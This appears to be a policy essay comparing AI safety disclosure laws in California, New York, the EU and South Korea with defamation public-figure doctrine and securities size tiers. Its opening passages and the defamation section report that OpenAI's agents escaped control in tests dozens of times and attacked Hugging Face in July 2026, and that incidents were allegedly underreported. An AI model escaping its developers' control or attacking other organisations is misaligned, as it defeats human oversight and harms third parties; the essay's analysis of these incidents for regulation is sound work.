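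If California's allegations are correct, OpenAI's voluntary reports were incomplete. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, alleging that it had put the public in danger and given a misleading picture of how it handled safety. OpenAI told investigators that agents had slipped out of its control in tests more than 80 times, according to the complaint, but it had made only 27 of these cases public. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

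The reported claims rest on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law. The state would need to prove 400 violations of that law, at $2,500 each, to match the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. It also seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, which could matter much more to the company. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office was still monitoring compliance with SB 53 in December, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

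The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. On this view, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check them. Singer and colleagues conclude that California must become better able to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case strongly supports the second point, because investigators learned of the other incidents after the state had opened a formal investigation. A graded disclosure law cannot depend on a formal investigation each time.

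### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act now uses SB 53's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

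The main differences from California are a shorter reporting deadline and a registration requirement. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, instead of 15 days. Large developers must also register through a portal with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, identify their owners and contribute to the office's costs. A regulator with a list of covered companies can notice when one hasn't filed a report, whereas California's SB 53 depends on each developer to recognise that the law applies to it.

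Illinois followed with SB 315. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, considers compulsory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

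SB 53 and RAISE impose duties only on model developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would also have bound auditors and companies that rent out computing power. Cloud providers know roughly how much computation their customers buy, so leaving them out removes one of the few independent checks on whether a developer has crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### The European Union

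The EU's AI Act puts every provider of a general-purpose model in its lower tier. Under a rough test in the European Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of California's threshold, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is in the upper tier.

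The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and doesn't pose a systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier.

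The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new and objective reasons.

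A developer in California has to exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds to enter the upper tier, while in the EU either high compute or a designation is enough. A start-up with no revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under SB 53 but the full set of duties in the EU. The EU's approach is better at covering small companies with dangerous models, but it costs more to run because officials have to read rebuttals, gather evidence for designations and defend their decisions on both in court.

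Developers in the upper tier must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Most of this information goes to the AI Office, not the public. A company that signs the voluntary code of practice has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health. These categories cover a serious breach even if nobody is hurt, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit them far more easily than it fits those in SB 53.

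Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation behind Composer 2, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the original, well above the threshold. Cursor's duties would cover only its modification, and Moonshot would remain responsible for documenting the base model, Kimi.

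These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. It can also change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California gave up this kind of flexibility when it removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions.

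### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties begin at 10²⁶ operations of computation, but a system must also meet the implementing decree's conditions on how advanced the technology is and how severe the risk is. The developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way of responding to accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the law doesn't require it to publish them. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

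The Korean law uses revenue and reach to determine which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. A company must appoint one if it has more than 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in total yearly revenue, more than 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of more than 1 million users a day in Korea. The representative files the company's safety results, so the ministry has someone within its jurisdiction to pursue if the results aren't filed.

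### Labels and chatbot notices

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act apply to deployed systems of any size. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, so the furniture shop's chatbot needs a notice even if it has ten customers a week. Article 50 also requires AI output to carry machine-readable marks. Anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, as must anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties began to apply in August 2026, though systems already on the market got a few extra months to add the marks.

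California's AI Transparency Act covers companies that produce a generative AI system with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. They must offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether the system made a particular image, video or audio clip. They must also embed hidden information about the origin of each file and let users add a visible label. The law does not cover text. A 2025 amendment set the starting date at August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from January 2027. Those duties apply above 2 million monthly users, far below the 45 million at which the EU's strictest platform rules begin.

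The threshold makes sense for the detection tool, which costs money to build and is useful mainly when a lot of the system's output is in circulation. It makes less sense for the hidden marks, because someone who wants to deceive people with a fake video can use an app with 900,000 users, and California's law won't require that app to mark the video.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to operators of companion chatbots regardless of their size. They must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. Governor Newsom signed several more chatbot bills in 2026, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). South Korea also requires notices and labels for generative AI regardless of the number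 of users.

| Law and tier | Trigger | Main disclosure duty | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Basic facts about each model; critical safety incidents | Public; Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus more than $500 million in revenue with affiliates | Safety framework and risk summaries; summaries on internal use | Public; Office of Emergency Services |
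| New York RAISE Act, large developers (from 2027) | As in California | As in California, with incidents in 72 hours and registration | Public; Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Roughly 10²³ operations and general abilities | Documentation; information for firms building on the model; training data summary | AI Office on request; those firms; public |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Notification, risk documentation, serious incidents | Commission and its AI Office |
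| South Korea AI Basic Act, safety duties | 10²⁶ operations and further conditions | Results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| California AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million monthly users | Detection tool; hidden and visible labels | Users and the public |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | None | Chatbot notices; marks on AI output; deepfake disclosure | Anyone who uses the system or sees its output |

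### Bills that would move the thresholds

California legislators introduced several bills on 7 December 2026, all of which are still proposals. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would also redefine a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion, spends $400 million a year on research and sells nothing is in the lower tier under SB 53 but would move to the upper tier under AB 1.

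AB 1 would also extend incident reporting to the kinds of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026. Developers would have to report them within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. State-assigned evaluators would work inside the large companies, so the government would no longer depend entirely on what developers chose to write down.

Another proposal, SB 27, would require frontier developers to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. Charnock and colleagues would share similar information only with regulators and trusted outsiders, because they fear that rivals who saw it would speed up. The bill would also let the state limit the computing power that companies spend on having AI improve itself, which might weaken the incentive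 to speed up. Legislators also introduced SB 11, which would impose a moratorium, and SB 13.

These bills follow a report from the state's Government Operations Agency in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, compulsory independent testing and wider incident reporting. These recommendations are separate from the Department of Technology's review of the definitions. If legislators adopted the baseline, developers well below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have safety duties for the first time, and the thresholds would determine only which developers had additional duties.

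Three proposals for a federal regulator were pending in Congress in early December, according to the newsletter Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval to release them. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards. None would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to work out which tiers of California's and New York's laws they fell under.

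## Classifying by judgment: public figures in defamation law

Most current AI laws use numerical thresholds to classify developers. In defamation cases, American judges have classified people by prominence since the 1960s without a fixed cutoff. They consider what each person did and how much public attention the person received. Judges can therefore distinguish cases that a threshold would treat alike, but the method is slow and leaves both sides of a lawsuit much to argue about.

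### What public-figure status changes

Someone who sues for defamation must show that the defendant published a damaging falsehood and was at fault. The plaintiff's status determines how serious the fault must be. In Alabama, for example, a private person must prove negligence, or a lack of reasonable care, as Kennedy explains in *Public figures, private figures and why the difference matters* (2026). A public figure must prove a knowing or reckless falsehood, which courts call "actual malice" although it doesn't require spite.

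Suppose a newspaper reports that police have arrested a builder, but the reporter has confused him with another man of the same name. One phone call would have exposed the mistake, so the builder, as a private person, could win a defamation suit. If he were a television star, he would probably lose, because the reporter believed the story.

The rule began with *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. As Desai recounts in *Speech, Citizenry, and the Market* (2013), the newspaper had printed an advertisement criticising Alabama's treatment of civil rights protesters. It had not checked the advertisement's facts, and some were wrong. An Alabama official sued. The Supreme Court held that public officials must prove actual malice, because errors are inevitable in free debate and critics who had to guarantee every fact would keep quiet even when they were right.

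Three years later, in *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts*, the court extended the rule to public figures. The decision covered two cases, which Justice Clark describes in *Vegod Corp. v. American Broadcasting Companies, Inc.* (1979). One plaintiff was the athletic director of a state university, although a private corporation employed him. The other was a retired army officer who had thrown himself into a dispute over admitting a Black student to a university. The court held that both were public figures but gave no general definition of the term.

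It came closer to one in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* (1974). Gertz was a lawyer for the family of a man whom a Chicago policeman had murdered. A magazine falsely claimed that he had arranged a "frame-up" of the policeman and called him a "Communist-fronter". The lower courts ruled for the magazine because the subject was a public issue. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that a private person doesn't lose protection just because the topic matters to the public. It gave two reasons for treating public and private people differently:

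1. Public figures usually have better access to the media, so they can reply to a falsehood. Private people have less chance to reply and are easier to injure.
2. Public figures have usually exposed themselves voluntarily to the risk of false statements, by seeking a prominent role. Private people haven't, so they deserve compensation more.

The court admitted that the first reason has limits, since "the truth rarely catches up with a lie".

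The Court also described two main kinds of public figure. A few people are so famous or powerful that they are public figures for all purposes. More often, someone takes a prominent part in one controversy and becomes a public figure only for that controversy. Gertz was neither, because he had played only a small part in the inquest into the death, had never discussed the case with the press, and was unknown to every prospective juror at his trial.

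A plaintiff's status also affects damages. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover damages for actual injury, but not punitive damages. Any plaintiff, public or private, must prove actual malice to recover punitive damages, at least when the falsehood concerns a public issue.

### How judges classified a supermarket executive

*Gertz* described public figures but gave lower courts little guidance on how to recognise them. In *Waldbaum v. Fairchild Publications, Inc*, Judge Tamm (1980) set out a method for the federal appeals court in Washington, and courts elsewhere have used it since.

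Eric Waldbaum had been president of Greenbelt, a consumer cooperative with about 38,500 members that owned supermarkets, furniture shops and service stations. He campaigned within the industry for unit pricing, which lets shoppers compare packages of different sizes, and for readable dates on food. He also held meetings on supermarket practices and energy policy and invited the press to them.

Greenbelt's board dismissed Waldbaum in March 1976. *Supermarket News*, a trade paper, ran five sentences about it on page 35, including one that said the cooperative had been losing money and retrenching. Waldbaum said this was false and sued for $75,000. He admitted that he couldn't prove actual malice, so the case depended entirely on whether he was a public figure.

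A judge first decides whether the plaintiff is a public figure for all purposes. Tamm reserved this category for celebrities whose names are household words. Evidence can include surveys of name recognition, past press coverage, and signs that others change their behaviour because of what the plaintiff does. Tamm justified the loss of protection partly by the power that fame brings. He wrote that the media act as a check on famous people, and "that check must be strongest when the subject's influence is strongest". The publisher conceded that Waldbaum wasn't famous enough for this category, so the court went on to the three steps for deciding whether he was a limited-purpose public figure.

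The judge **isolates the controversy** by looking for a real dispute that people were already discussing and whose outcome would affect people outside it, not just one that made them curious. In *Time v. Firestone* (1976), a wealthy couple's divorce involved a 17-month trial and produced 88 articles in Florida newspapers, and the wife gave press conferences. The Supreme Court still held that she was a private figure, because a divorce wasn't the kind of public controversy it had in mind. In Waldbaum's case, Tamm found overlapping disputes over whether cooperatives were a viable form of business and whether Greenbelt's new policies were wise. Shoppers and rival shops had a stake in both.

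**The court weighs the plaintiff's role.** The plaintiff must have played more than a minor part, either by trying to influence the outcome or by holding a position from which people could realistically expect him to. Running a prominent company isn't enough by itself, because many executives carry out policies without taking a public stand on them. Waldbaum had been a leading advocate of unit pricing before he joined Greenbelt. As its president, he made the cooperative a leader in the practice and insisted on approving the contents of its monthly newspaper.

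**The falsehood must be germane to the plaintiff's part in the controversy.** Waldbaum wanted other shops to adopt his ideas, so it mattered whether the company that had tried them was making money. A false report about his marriage would not have been germane.

Waldbaum was therefore a limited-purpose public figure and lost his case, though the court did not decide whether the article was true. The publisher had submitted 31 press cuttings. Of these, 22 dated from his presidency, and only ten of those named him. A threshold based on press coverage could easily have missed him, but the judges could consider how he had used his position.

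Under this method, a singer who falls just short of being a household name and has joined no controversy is a private person, while someone much less well known can be a public figure for a single dispute. Tamm defended this seemingly odd result by reasoning that the press can presume a celebrity has influence in many areas, but for anyone less famous, a court has to find the particular area in which the person has influence.

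### When a company is a public figure

Companies, which can also sue for defamation, are even harder to classify. Judge Smith (1993), in *Snead v. Redland Aggregates Ltd*, quoted an earlier judge's remark that sorting plaintiffs into public and private "is much like trying to nail a jellyfish to the wall".

Snead, the chairman of a Texas railway company, had helped develop a train that could unload gravel without special equipment at the destination. He showed it to Redland, an English quarrying company, and to Standard, which built railway wagons. After the two companies built their own version, Snead sued them over trade secrets and issued a press release accusing them of "international theft" and "industrial espionage". They sued him for libel in return.

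Smith found that the two reasons in *Gertz* led to no general rule for companies. A media company or a large conglomerate can easily reply to a critic, but most companies can't. Some companies seek public attention and most don't. He suggested that courts examine each company individually, considering three factors among others:

- how well known it is to ordinary people in the area
- what business it is in, since companies that sell to consumers are more likely to become household names
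- how often and how intensely the media cover it

Redland and Standard were private figures by all three. Several trade publications had reprinted the press release, but Smith held that fame within an industry wasn't enough, because almost everyone is well known to some small group.

These factors would work badly as a test for AI disclosure because they depend on how well known a company is, and many people who rely on a model don't know who made it. A developer that sells its model only to other businesses could affect millions of people through those businesses' products while remaining as obscure to the public as Redland.

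Clark's opinion in *Vegod* concerned two firms running the closing-down sale of the City of Paris, a San Francisco department store that had opened in 1850. A television station reported that the Better Business Bureau, a consumer watchdog, had accused the firms of deceiving shoppers with false bargains. The firms conceded that they couldn't prove actual malice, but California's Supreme Court ruled that they were private figures. The store's closure might have been a public controversy, but the firms hadn't campaigned for it, and neither doing business with people in a controversy nor advertising goods to the public made them part of it.

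Clark also endorsed treating companies and individuals equally. A shopkeeper can turn a one-person business into a corporation, while a very large business can operate as a partnership, so legal form is weak evidence of size or power. AI legislators have the same reason not to base tiers on legal form.

Desai would make many more companies public figures. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court gave corporations much the same right to speak about politics as people. Desai argues that companies with the speech rights of citizens should have to tolerate criticism as prominent citizens do. He would treat Caterpillar, Mattel and Coca-Cola as public figures for all purposes.

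One of Desai's tests is for consistency. US trademark law gives extra protection to nationally famous brands, and he argues that if a company can claim that protection, courts should also treat it as famous when it sues a critic. Legislators could apply similar reasoning to an AI developer that tells investors it has 100 million users but tells a regulator it has 20 million.

Desai would apply the three steps leniently to less famous companies. Even a little-known firm could become a limited-purpose public figure by negotiating a tax break with its city. A false claim that Mattel supports war, however, still wouldn't be germane to anything Mattel had campaigned on. Desai would also extend the actual malice standard to trademark and false advertising law, which he acknowledges could weaken agencies that regulate what companies say. That would be a serious drawback in AI regulation, where California's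 SB 53 already relies on a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

### How the parties bend the test

A publisher has a strong incentive to make the plaintiff look prominent, and the easiest way is to create that prominence. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a US senator ridiculed public spending on a scientist's research. The scientist received attention afterwards, but the Supreme Court held that he was a private figure. It ruled that people accused of defamation "cannot, by their own conduct, create their own defense".

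Tamm concluded from this that courts should judge a plaintiff's prominence as it stood before the disputed statement appeared. Otherwise a newspaper could print a falsehood about an unknown person, wait for the uproar, and cite the uproar as proof of fame. Smith rejected a similar argument in *Snead*, where the chairman claimed that his accusations were a matter of public concern partly because he had made them in a press release. Smith replied that nobody could create public concern simply by issuing a press release.

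The parties can also argue over what the controversy was. The publisher wants a definition narrow enough to make the plaintiff look important but wide enough to include the false statement. The plaintiff wants one so wide that his role looks minor, or so narrow that it excludes the statement. Tamm declined to favour wide or narrow definitions. He noted that a person could be a public figure for one phase of a dispute and a private person for the rest.

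The disagreement in *Vegod* shows how much depends on this choice. The judges agreed on what the sale organisers had done but not on what the controversy was about. The majority assumed it was about the end of a landmark shop, in which the organisers had played no part. Justice Newman, dissenting with the chief justice's support, thought it was about closing-down sales in inner cities, which would put the organisers at its centre.

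In one Alabama case, the court treated a college coach named Cottrell as a limited-purpose public figure for a statement by the NCAA, which runs US college sport, but as a private figure for statements by another defendant, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The court spent much of its 118-page decision on whether the plaintiffs were public or private figures.

Another category, involuntary public figures, is disputed. These people become prominent without seeking it, and the Supreme Court said in *Gertz* that they "must be exceedingly rare". They may be able to reply through the media, but they haven't volunteered for the risk, so only one of the court's two reasons applies to them. One of Tamm's examples was a retired celebrity whom the press still pursues. He thought such a person could remain a public figure because their influence and access to the media might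 both continue. He made an exception for someone who was drawn into a dispute but rejected any role in it. But he warned that refusing interviews might not be enough for someone whose career still attracts attention.

This category is even harder to apply to companies. Desai argues that a company can't escape public-figure status by saying it never wanted attention, while Smith took into account that Redland and Standard had entered their dispute unwillingly. Hugging Face was similarly forced into a public argument about AI systems escaping control when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. If it sued over a false report about the attack, Smith's approach would favour treating it as a private figure, at least on that subject, unless it had already taken a prominent part in the argument.

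### Claiming to be private

Prominent people have an incentive to play down their prominence. Alan Dershowitz, a former Harvard law professor who defended President Donald Trump in his 2020 Senate impeachment trial, recently tried to do so. CNN commentators said his argument meant that a president could commit crimes such as bribery to win re-election, but Dershowitz had said that acts for personal financial gain would still be impeachable. He sued for $300 million and lost because the appeals court found that the evidence pointed to the commentators' "sincere—if mistaken or even overwrought—belief" in what they had said, the ABA Journal reported.

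His lawyers asked the Supreme Court to reconsider *Sullivan*. *Reply to Brief in Opposition* (Sekulow, Sekulow and colleagues, 2026) stresses that he was a private lawyer with no government power, immunity or press office. CNN had argued that his work for the president gave him a quasi-governmental role. Sekulow and colleagues replied that the same logic would cover every lawyer and consultant whom an official hires. This was a good objection to calling him a public official, but it didn't show that he was an obscure private citizen. He had taken a leading part in a national controversy, and the falsehood was about his argument in it. He also had a chance to respond, since CNN told the court that it had put him on air twice in the following days.

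The brief went further and proposed limiting the actual malice rule to officials. People who become prominent through public life would then have the same protection as anyone else. The head of the largest AI company would count as a private person because they held no government office, however much influence the company had over its users or legislation.

The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 29 June 2026 in a brief, unexplained order (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court won't revive Alan Dershowitz's $300 million defamation suit against CNN*). The refusal leaves CNN's victory and the existing rules in place but doesn't rule that those rules are correct. Justice Thomas (2026), dissenting in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, wrote that the standard for public figures has no basis in the Constitution's text or history. He believes that the founding generation gave prominent people,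 if anything, a stronger claim to damages. Only Justice Neil Gorsuch joined him, and the court needs four votes to take a case. No other current justice has shown interest in reconsidering *Sullivan* (Quinn, *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*).

Two months later, *The New York Times* lost a libel case for the first time in more than 60 years. In March 2023 it had wrongly reported that Kai Spears, a University of Alabama basketball player, was in a car at the scene of a fatal shooting, and it corrected the story days later. A jury awarded Spears $9.25 million on 20 August 2026, according to CBS News' *New York Times defamed ex-college basketball player Kai Spears* (2026).

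Nobody at the trial had to work through the three steps to decide whether Spears was a public figure, though a player on a leading college team might plausibly be one. A reporter who covered the trial told Kennedy that both sides had agreed beforehand that Spears was private because he was a walk-on, a player without an athletic scholarship. The judge also described him as a private individual. The newspaper hadn't claimed otherwise in its early attempt to have the case dismissed, as Turley observed in *New York Times Loses Effort to Block Kai Spears Defamation Action* (2023). The verdict is therefore of little help in determining the status of other college athletes.

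The agreement mattered because the reporter had relied almost entirely on an anonymous source. A jury could find that negligent even if he believed the story, and the paper's lawyer called it an honest mistake. In 2023 a judge had dismissed Spears's separate privacy claim, which required actual malice, because Spears hadn't alleged enough facts to support it. His private status doesn't settle the whole award, because about $7.5 million of it was punitive damages, which *Gertz* allows only with actual malice. Kennedy expects the paper to appeal that part.

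The paper's lawyer also pointed out that Spears received a full scholarship for the following season. Kennedy takes this as a sign that the paper might argue on appeal that Spears was a public figure. Under Tamm's rule, a scholarship awarded after the article shouldn't count, since the question is how prominent Spears was when the paper named him.

McCann and Chavez-Salinas (2026), in *The Gist of It*, worry that courts will be too quick to classify college athletes as public figures. Athletes can now earn money from their names and images, and some have large followings online. But many remain fairly obscure and have few ways of answering a national newspaper. Income and follower counts can make a person look powerful, but they don't show that anyone would listen to that person's reply.

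### A developer that campaigns on one risk

Suppose an AI developer with 200 employees campaigns for a law requiring companies to test whether their models can help someone build a biological weapon. Its chief executive speaks at legislative hearings, and the company buys newspaper advertisements supporting the bill. It publishes its own tests as an example for the industry, and two competitors adopt them. Few people outside the industry have heard of it, so it isn't a public figure for all purposes.

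The controversy is whether the law should require these tests. Legislators and scientists were debating this before the campaign began, and the outcome would affect people who have never used the company's products. The developer's role is also substantial, because it tried to influence the result and competitors changed their practices. If it had only advertised its chatbot as safe, *Vegod* would suggest that it had not joined the controversy. Desai would be more willing to treat public safety claims as taking part in it.

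At the third step, the developer's status depends on what a critic says about it. Here are four false statements that a newspaper might publish:

| False statement | Germane to the campaign? | Fault the developer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| It hid a biological test that its model failed | Yes, it concerns the tests it promotes | Actual malice |
| It supports the bill only to hurt a competitor | Yes, it concerns its motives | Actual malice |
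| It trained its model on pirated novels | No | Negligence in a state such as Alabama |
| Its chatbot gives dangerous advice about tax | No | Negligence in a state such as Alabama |

The newspaper would have reason to define the controversy as whether the public can trust AI companies, because all four statements would then look germane. The developer might reply that the controversy concerned one clause of one bill, and that even its motives were irrelevant. A judge would have to look at what people were debating before the article appeared.

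Compulsory disclosures complicate the second step. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so publishing one doesn't show that a company chose to enter a public debate. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about Mrs Firestone, who had to go to court to get a divorce. A developer that goes beyond the required framework and pays to promote its own tests as a national standard has a much weaker claim to be a reluctant participant.

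### What disclosure law can borrow

The most useful idea for AI law is a duty limited to one subject. A developer could face heavier requirements for biological risks without having to report in the same detail on everything else. Suppose a full report covers eight kinds of risk at $250,000 each, or $2 million in total. A small company whose model is dangerous in only one of these ways could report on that risk for $250,000, and the regulator would still receive the information it most needs.

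This works only if someone can define the subject in advance. A duty to report on "biological risks" leaves room for the same arguments about scope as the term "public controversy" does in defamation law. It is unclear, for example, whether the duty covers a model that gives no help with making a pathogen but explains how to order equipment without attracting attention. Legislators could reduce such disputes by naming the tests that trigger the duty and the information the company must then disclose.

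Tamm's emphasis on influence is also useful. He looked for people who were trying to affect a dispute or could realistically be expected to affect it. A disclosure law should use only the second criterion. If campaigning triggered the duty, the developer in the example would have to report on its biological tests, while a competitor with an equally dangerous model could avoid the duty by staying silent. Companies would learn not to talk about risks. A law that burdened companies for joining a political debate would also invite a First Amendment challenge.

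The rule against creating one's own evidence applies in part to disclosure law. A regulator shouldn't be able to investigate an unknown company, publicise the investigation, and treat the resulting headlines as proof of the company's reach. If a law fixes the date on which it measures users or revenue, everyone can check which duties applied at the time of an incident. But unlike a libel court, a disclosure law also has to set duties for the future. A company that was small when it released a model and has since gained 50 million users may need to start publishing usage figures, even if it had no such duty at release.

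Voluntary exposure is a reason for prominent people to put up with criticism, but it doesn't apply well to AI developers, because avoiding publicity doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous. The other reason in *Gertz*, access to the media, doesn't justify a disclosure duty either, because a company that can answer criticism may still withhold the facts its critics need.

Unlike a transparency obligation, public-figure status exposes a person to other people's speech but doesn't require that person to speak. Waldbaum lost his libel claim, but no court ordered him to publish Greenbelt's accounts. A newspaper writing about a cooperative's finances could interview its members or competitors, but a reporter who wants to know whether an unreleased model failed a safety test may have no one to ask outside the company. Freedom to criticise the developer is of little use without that information.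 The First Amendment, which protects the reporter in a defamation case, can also protect the developer from having to publish the test result.

Defamation law also differs in timing, because a judge can decide a person's status after the disputed article has appeared. Waldbaum waited four years for the appeals court's answer. A developer has to know before it releases a model whether it owes a safety report, so AI laws that sort by judgment need someone, such as a regulator with the power to designate, to decide in advance.

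## Classifying by number: size tiers in securities disclosure

A company can usually work out its duties under US securities law in advance, because most of the tests are numerical. Securities are investments such as shares and bonds, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates their sale and trading. Companies that exceed certain thresholds must publish regular reports, and the larger ones have stricter duties. The reports are meant for investors, so the law sorts companies mainly by how much outsiders have invested in them.

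### Three ways into public reporting

The most familiar trigger for disclosure duties is a stock exchange listing. Section 12(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires companies to register any shares that trade on a national exchange, as the SEC noted when it revised its rules in 1996. A company must also report if it offers securities to the public. Before the sale it files a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks, and afterwards it must keep reporting for at least the rest of that financial year. Section 12(g) covers companies that have many shareholders but have neither listed their shares nor made a public offering.

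Companies on all three routes must file an annual report, three quarterly reports and prompt notices of major events. When a company registers under section 12(g), its insiders must also report their trades in its shares, and anyone who owns 5% or more must disclose the stake, according to Securities Law Blog's *Section 12(g) Registration* (2021).

Size tiers in securities disclosure don't depend on what a company makes or how many people use it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October 2026. Yet the company published full financial accounts only when it decided to list. A disclosure duty built around outside investors can fail to cover a powerful company as long as it raises money privately.

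### From 500 holders to 2,000

Section 12(g) dates from 1964. Before then, the owner of a listed share could read regular reports on the company, but someone who bought shares over the counter, through a dealer instead of an exchange, often couldn't. Congress wanted to give both groups of investors similar protection. Sargent's *The Securities Acts Amendments of 1964* described obligations that over-the-counter companies had never faced.

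A company had to register if it had more than $1 million in assets and at least 500 holders of record (people or firms listed in its books as owning its shares). The number of holders was a proxy for public interest in the company, while the asset test spared companies too small to bear the cost. The act phased the rule in, starting with companies that had 750 holders and adding those with 500 two years later.

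The SEC eventually raised the asset threshold to $10 million, but the holder threshold stayed at 500 until the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012. Under the SEC's updated rules, a company must register within 120 days of the end of its financial year if it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who aren't accredited investors. Accredited investors are institutions and people the SEC presumes can look after themselves, such as someone with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home.

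A company with 1,950 holders, 450 of them not accredited, therefore has no duty to register, while one with 1,920 holders, 520 of them not accredited, must register. The lower limit for ordinary investors fits the law's purpose, because a retired teacher with $2,000 to invest can't demand accounts before buying, as an investment fund can.

Companies can leave some people out of the count. The JOBS Act excludes employees who received their shares as pay in private transactions, so a start-up can give shares to thousands of staff without having to report. The SEC also conditionally exempts shares sold through crowdfunding. A broker that holds shares for thousands of customers can count as a single holder of record, a weakness that has helped companies stay below the threshold.

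A registered company that drops back below 2,000 holders must usually keep reporting until it has fewer than 300, or fewer than 500 if its assets have stayed at or below $10 million for three years. A registered company with 1,000 accredited holders may therefore have to report while a competitor of the same size that never registered does not.

### Five overlapping statuses

The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) lists five partly overlapping statuses for reporting companies. Most depend on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders own. If a company has 10 million shares priced at $60 and its founders own 4 million of them, its float is $360 million.

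| Status | Current test | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filer | Float of at least $700 million | Annual report within 60 days; auditor's report on internal controls |
| Accelerated filer | Float from $75 million to just under $700 million, and revenue of at least $100 million | Annual report within 75 days; auditor's report on internal controls, unless also an emerging growth company |
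| Non-accelerated filer | All other reporting companies | Annual report within 90 days; no auditor's report on internal controls |
| Smaller reporting company | Float below $250 million, or revenue below $100 million and float below $700 million | Fewer years of accounts; less detail on executives' pay |
| Emerging growth company | Newly public, with revenue below $1.235 billion | No auditor's report on internal controls; less detail on executives' pay and no shareholder vote on it; more time to adopt new accounting standards |

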